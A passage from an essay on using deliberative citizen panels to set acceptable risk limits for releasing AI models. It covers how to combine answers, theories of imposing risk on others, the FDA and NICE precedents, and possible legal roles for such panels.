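| Four out of five must accept | 1 in a million | 4 of 5 | 0.001 |
| Everyone must accept | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The mean is a poor choice because it depends almost entirely on the most permissive person. If she raised her limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the mean would rise to about 1 in 50, although the other four would already have rejected 1 in 500. The median would stay the same. People also have little reason to exaggerate when the median is used. Someone whose real limit is 1 in a million can't make the median stricter by answering zero, because her real limit is already below it. If everyone prefers limits closer to their own, the median would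 also win a majority vote against any other figure.

The median can still be unstable. Suppose 255 of 500 participants choose 1 in 1,000 and 245 choose 1 in a million. The median is 1 in 1,000, but if six people in the larger group switched, it would fall to 1 in a million. Organisers should therefore publish all the answers as well as the median, and choose the rule for combining them before seeing the results.

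A unanimity rule protects everyone from a risk they haven't accepted, but it lets one person out of 500 block a technology that the others want. A limit of zero would rule out any model that could conceivably help an attacker. Some people who answer zero may mean it, while others may be protesting against AI companies or may not have considered what they would give up.

### Choosing risks for other people

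Using the median gives each participant an equal vote, but that doesn't show that the majority may impose its limit on the rest. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a friend looking after your savings shouldn't make a risky investment just because she would with her own money.

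Her theory makes it possible to estimate how much difference this would make. Let B be the benefit of releasing an AI model, L the loss if the harm happens and p its probability. In a simple application of the theory, the value of release is

(B − L) + r(1 − p) × L.

The first part, B − L, is the outcome if the harm happens. Avoiding the harm improves that outcome by L, and r turns the probability of avoiding it into a weight. If the weight equals the probability, the formula reduces to B − p × L, the simple model from the motorcycle example. A cautious person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability, for instance by squaring the probability.

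If the harm is 100 times as bad as the benefit is good, the acceptable risk is 1 in 100 in the simple model and about 1 in 200 for the person who squares the probability. To reach 1 in 10,000, someone would have to raise the probability to roughly the hundredth power. That person would value a 95% chance of a prize at less than 1% of the prize, which seems unreasonable.

With weights of this kind, a regulator who followed Buchak would tighten the limit for the sake of cautious people, but probably by less than a factor of 1,000. Most of the gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million would have to come from how people value the harm and the benefit, or from confusion about the numbers. Someone who gives special importance to certainty could have a much stricter limit, though philosophers disagree about whether that is rational.

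The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. If this right were absolute, nobody could drive a car, so he allows exceptions. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads.

A majority vote can fail this test. Suppose a new model would save lives in rich cities' hospitals, while the most likely attack would hit a port whose residents can't afford the treatment. Even if 70% of a national panel accepted the risk, the residents would bear the danger and get nothing in return. On Hansson's view, the government would first have to make the arrangement benefit them, perhaps by paying for their treatment or protecting the port. The panel could help judge whether the arrangement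 was fair, especially if it heard from the residents, but it couldn't waive the residents' right for them.

If the model were held back, patients it would have saved would also die. Someone who counts only expected deaths will treat the two groups of victims alike, but someone who begins with rights may think it worse to expose people to a new danger than to leave them without a new benefit. Panel members will probably disagree about this as well, and the limits they choose will depend partly on which view they take.

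### Other countries and future people

A sample of 500 people drawn from the whole world would include about 20 Americans. An American panel would consist of nothing else.

Political philosophers disagree about whether everyone affected by a law is entitled to a say in it, or only those subject to it. A Nigerian isn't subject to American rules on releasing AI models but could still die because those rules were too loose. Lafont argues that democracy can extend beyond the state without adopting the principle that everyone affected must have a say. In her 2017 essay, she also suggests that panels could do the most for democracy in international negotiations, where they could alert the public to decisions that governments and lobbyists would otherwise make out of sight.

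Organisers could put the same question to panels in several countries, but the panels might choose very different limits, as British and Swiss regulators did for large accidents. Even if a company sold different products in different countries, an AI-assisted virus could spread beyond the countries that accepted the risk. Governments would have to either apply the strictest country's limit everywhere or expose that country's people to more risk than they had accepted.

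A panel can't include people who haven't been born. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 may seem tolerable to a participant who expects to live another 40 years, but over 1,000 years it adds up to about a 10% chance. Later generations might also inherit the cures and wealth that the technology produced. Panel members can consider these generations' interests, and the briefing could show the risk over several centuries. Elections exclude future people too, so their absence is a reason to limit what any present majority may decide, whether of voters or of panel members.

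### How health regulators have used people's preferences

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in measuring how much risk people will accept. It commissioned a survey asking obese Americans how they would trade weight loss against the risks of medical devices. In January 2015 it approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, patients with a working device lost 8.5% more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the 10% target. The FDA also considered the survey because it showed that some patients would accept the risks for that much weight loss.

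In guidance completed in 2016, the FDA invites companies to submit such evidence and discusses patients' "maximum acceptable risk", another term for their acceptable risk level. Companies don't have to submit the evidence, and it doesn't replace the legal tests of safety and effectiveness. So patients' preferences helped with a close decision but did not set the limit.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because respondents were considering a device for themselves, and anyone who disliked the risk could refuse the operation. They also answered without deliberating.

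Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on whether treatments are worth their cost, faced a problem closer to the one with AI. Money spent on one patient isn't available for another, so NICE's rules affect people who have no say in them. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 volunteers, chosen to reflect the population, who heard from experts and discussed questions of value over several days. NICE drew on the council's reports when it wrote the principles that its advisory committees were supposed to follow.

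The council influenced NICE but had no power to decide. It advised against valuing people's health more highly because of their age, and NICE's principles were similar on this point. Most members also supported a "rule of rescue", which would allow extra spending to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE rejected the rule, explaining that it also had to consider the anonymous patients who would lose treatment as a result. The council didn't set how much NICE would normally pay for an additional year of healthy life.

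### Advice, a duty to respond or a binding limit

Aaronson and Moreno use a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to empowering them. At the top, the government promises the public, "We will implement what you decide." A deliberative poll on AI could have any of three roles on or near this scale.

| Role | What the regulator must do with the panel's limit | What the role requires |
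|---|---|---|
| Advice | Consider it | A sound sample, a clear question and published results |
| Trigger for official justification | Follow it, or publish reasons for departing from it | A law that creates the duty, a deadline and somebody to enforce it |
| Binding limit | Enforce it | A law that delegates the power, repeated independent polls, protection for heavily exposed groups, a right of appeal and an expiry date |

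A panel could advise on a risk limit without any new law. Since 1946, American agencies have generally had to publish proposed rules and accept comments on them, so organisers could submit the panel's limit as a comment. Courts expect agencies to answer significant comments. But this procedure applies to formal rules, and the main American AI commitments are voluntary. A company or government department could decline to reply to a panel's advice on those commitments.

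A legal duty to respond would close that gap. Lafont and Urbinati propose something similar for citizens' assemblies. The assemblies would review proposals from the public and send them to the authorities, who would have to discuss them, or in some cases to a referendum. A 2017 Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution, though parliament still makes the decision.

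Suppose a panel's limit is 1 in 100,000 per year, and experts put the risk from a new AI model at 1 in 20,000. Within 90 days, the regulator would have to require more safeguards or explain why it was accepting a risk five times the panel's limit. If it allowed the release and an attack followed, voters and legislators would know which officials had made the decision and why. This answers much of Lafont's objection, because the public can examine the reasons and the decision stays with people who answer to elected politicians.

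The duty would achieve little if officials could reply with a standard paragraph about balancing risks and benefits. The law could require them to state the harm, their estimate of its probability, and the limit they used instead. Weinberg suggests that organisers and independent auditors keep records of how officials weighed or discarded public input. A body outside the regulator, such as a court or a legislative committee, would also need the power to send back an inadequate answer.

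A binding limit would have to meet many more conditions. The legislature would have to delegate the decision openly and keep the power to reverse it, and it could ask for approval in a referendum. Fishkin proposes combining deliberation with elections, which would let the wider public vote after the sample had deliberated. Each poll would need its own briefing and organisers, since a mistake in a shared briefing could become law. People who faced unusual danger would need protection that a majority could not remove. The limit would also have to expire before the benefits and harms had changed too much.

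Even then, the regulator could enforce the limit only by comparing it with an estimate of the risk. If experts' estimates for the same model ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a binding limit of 1 in 100,000 would forbid its release under some estimates and allow it under others. Whoever chose the estimate would make the final decision, so the law would have to specify who that was and how others could challenge the choice.
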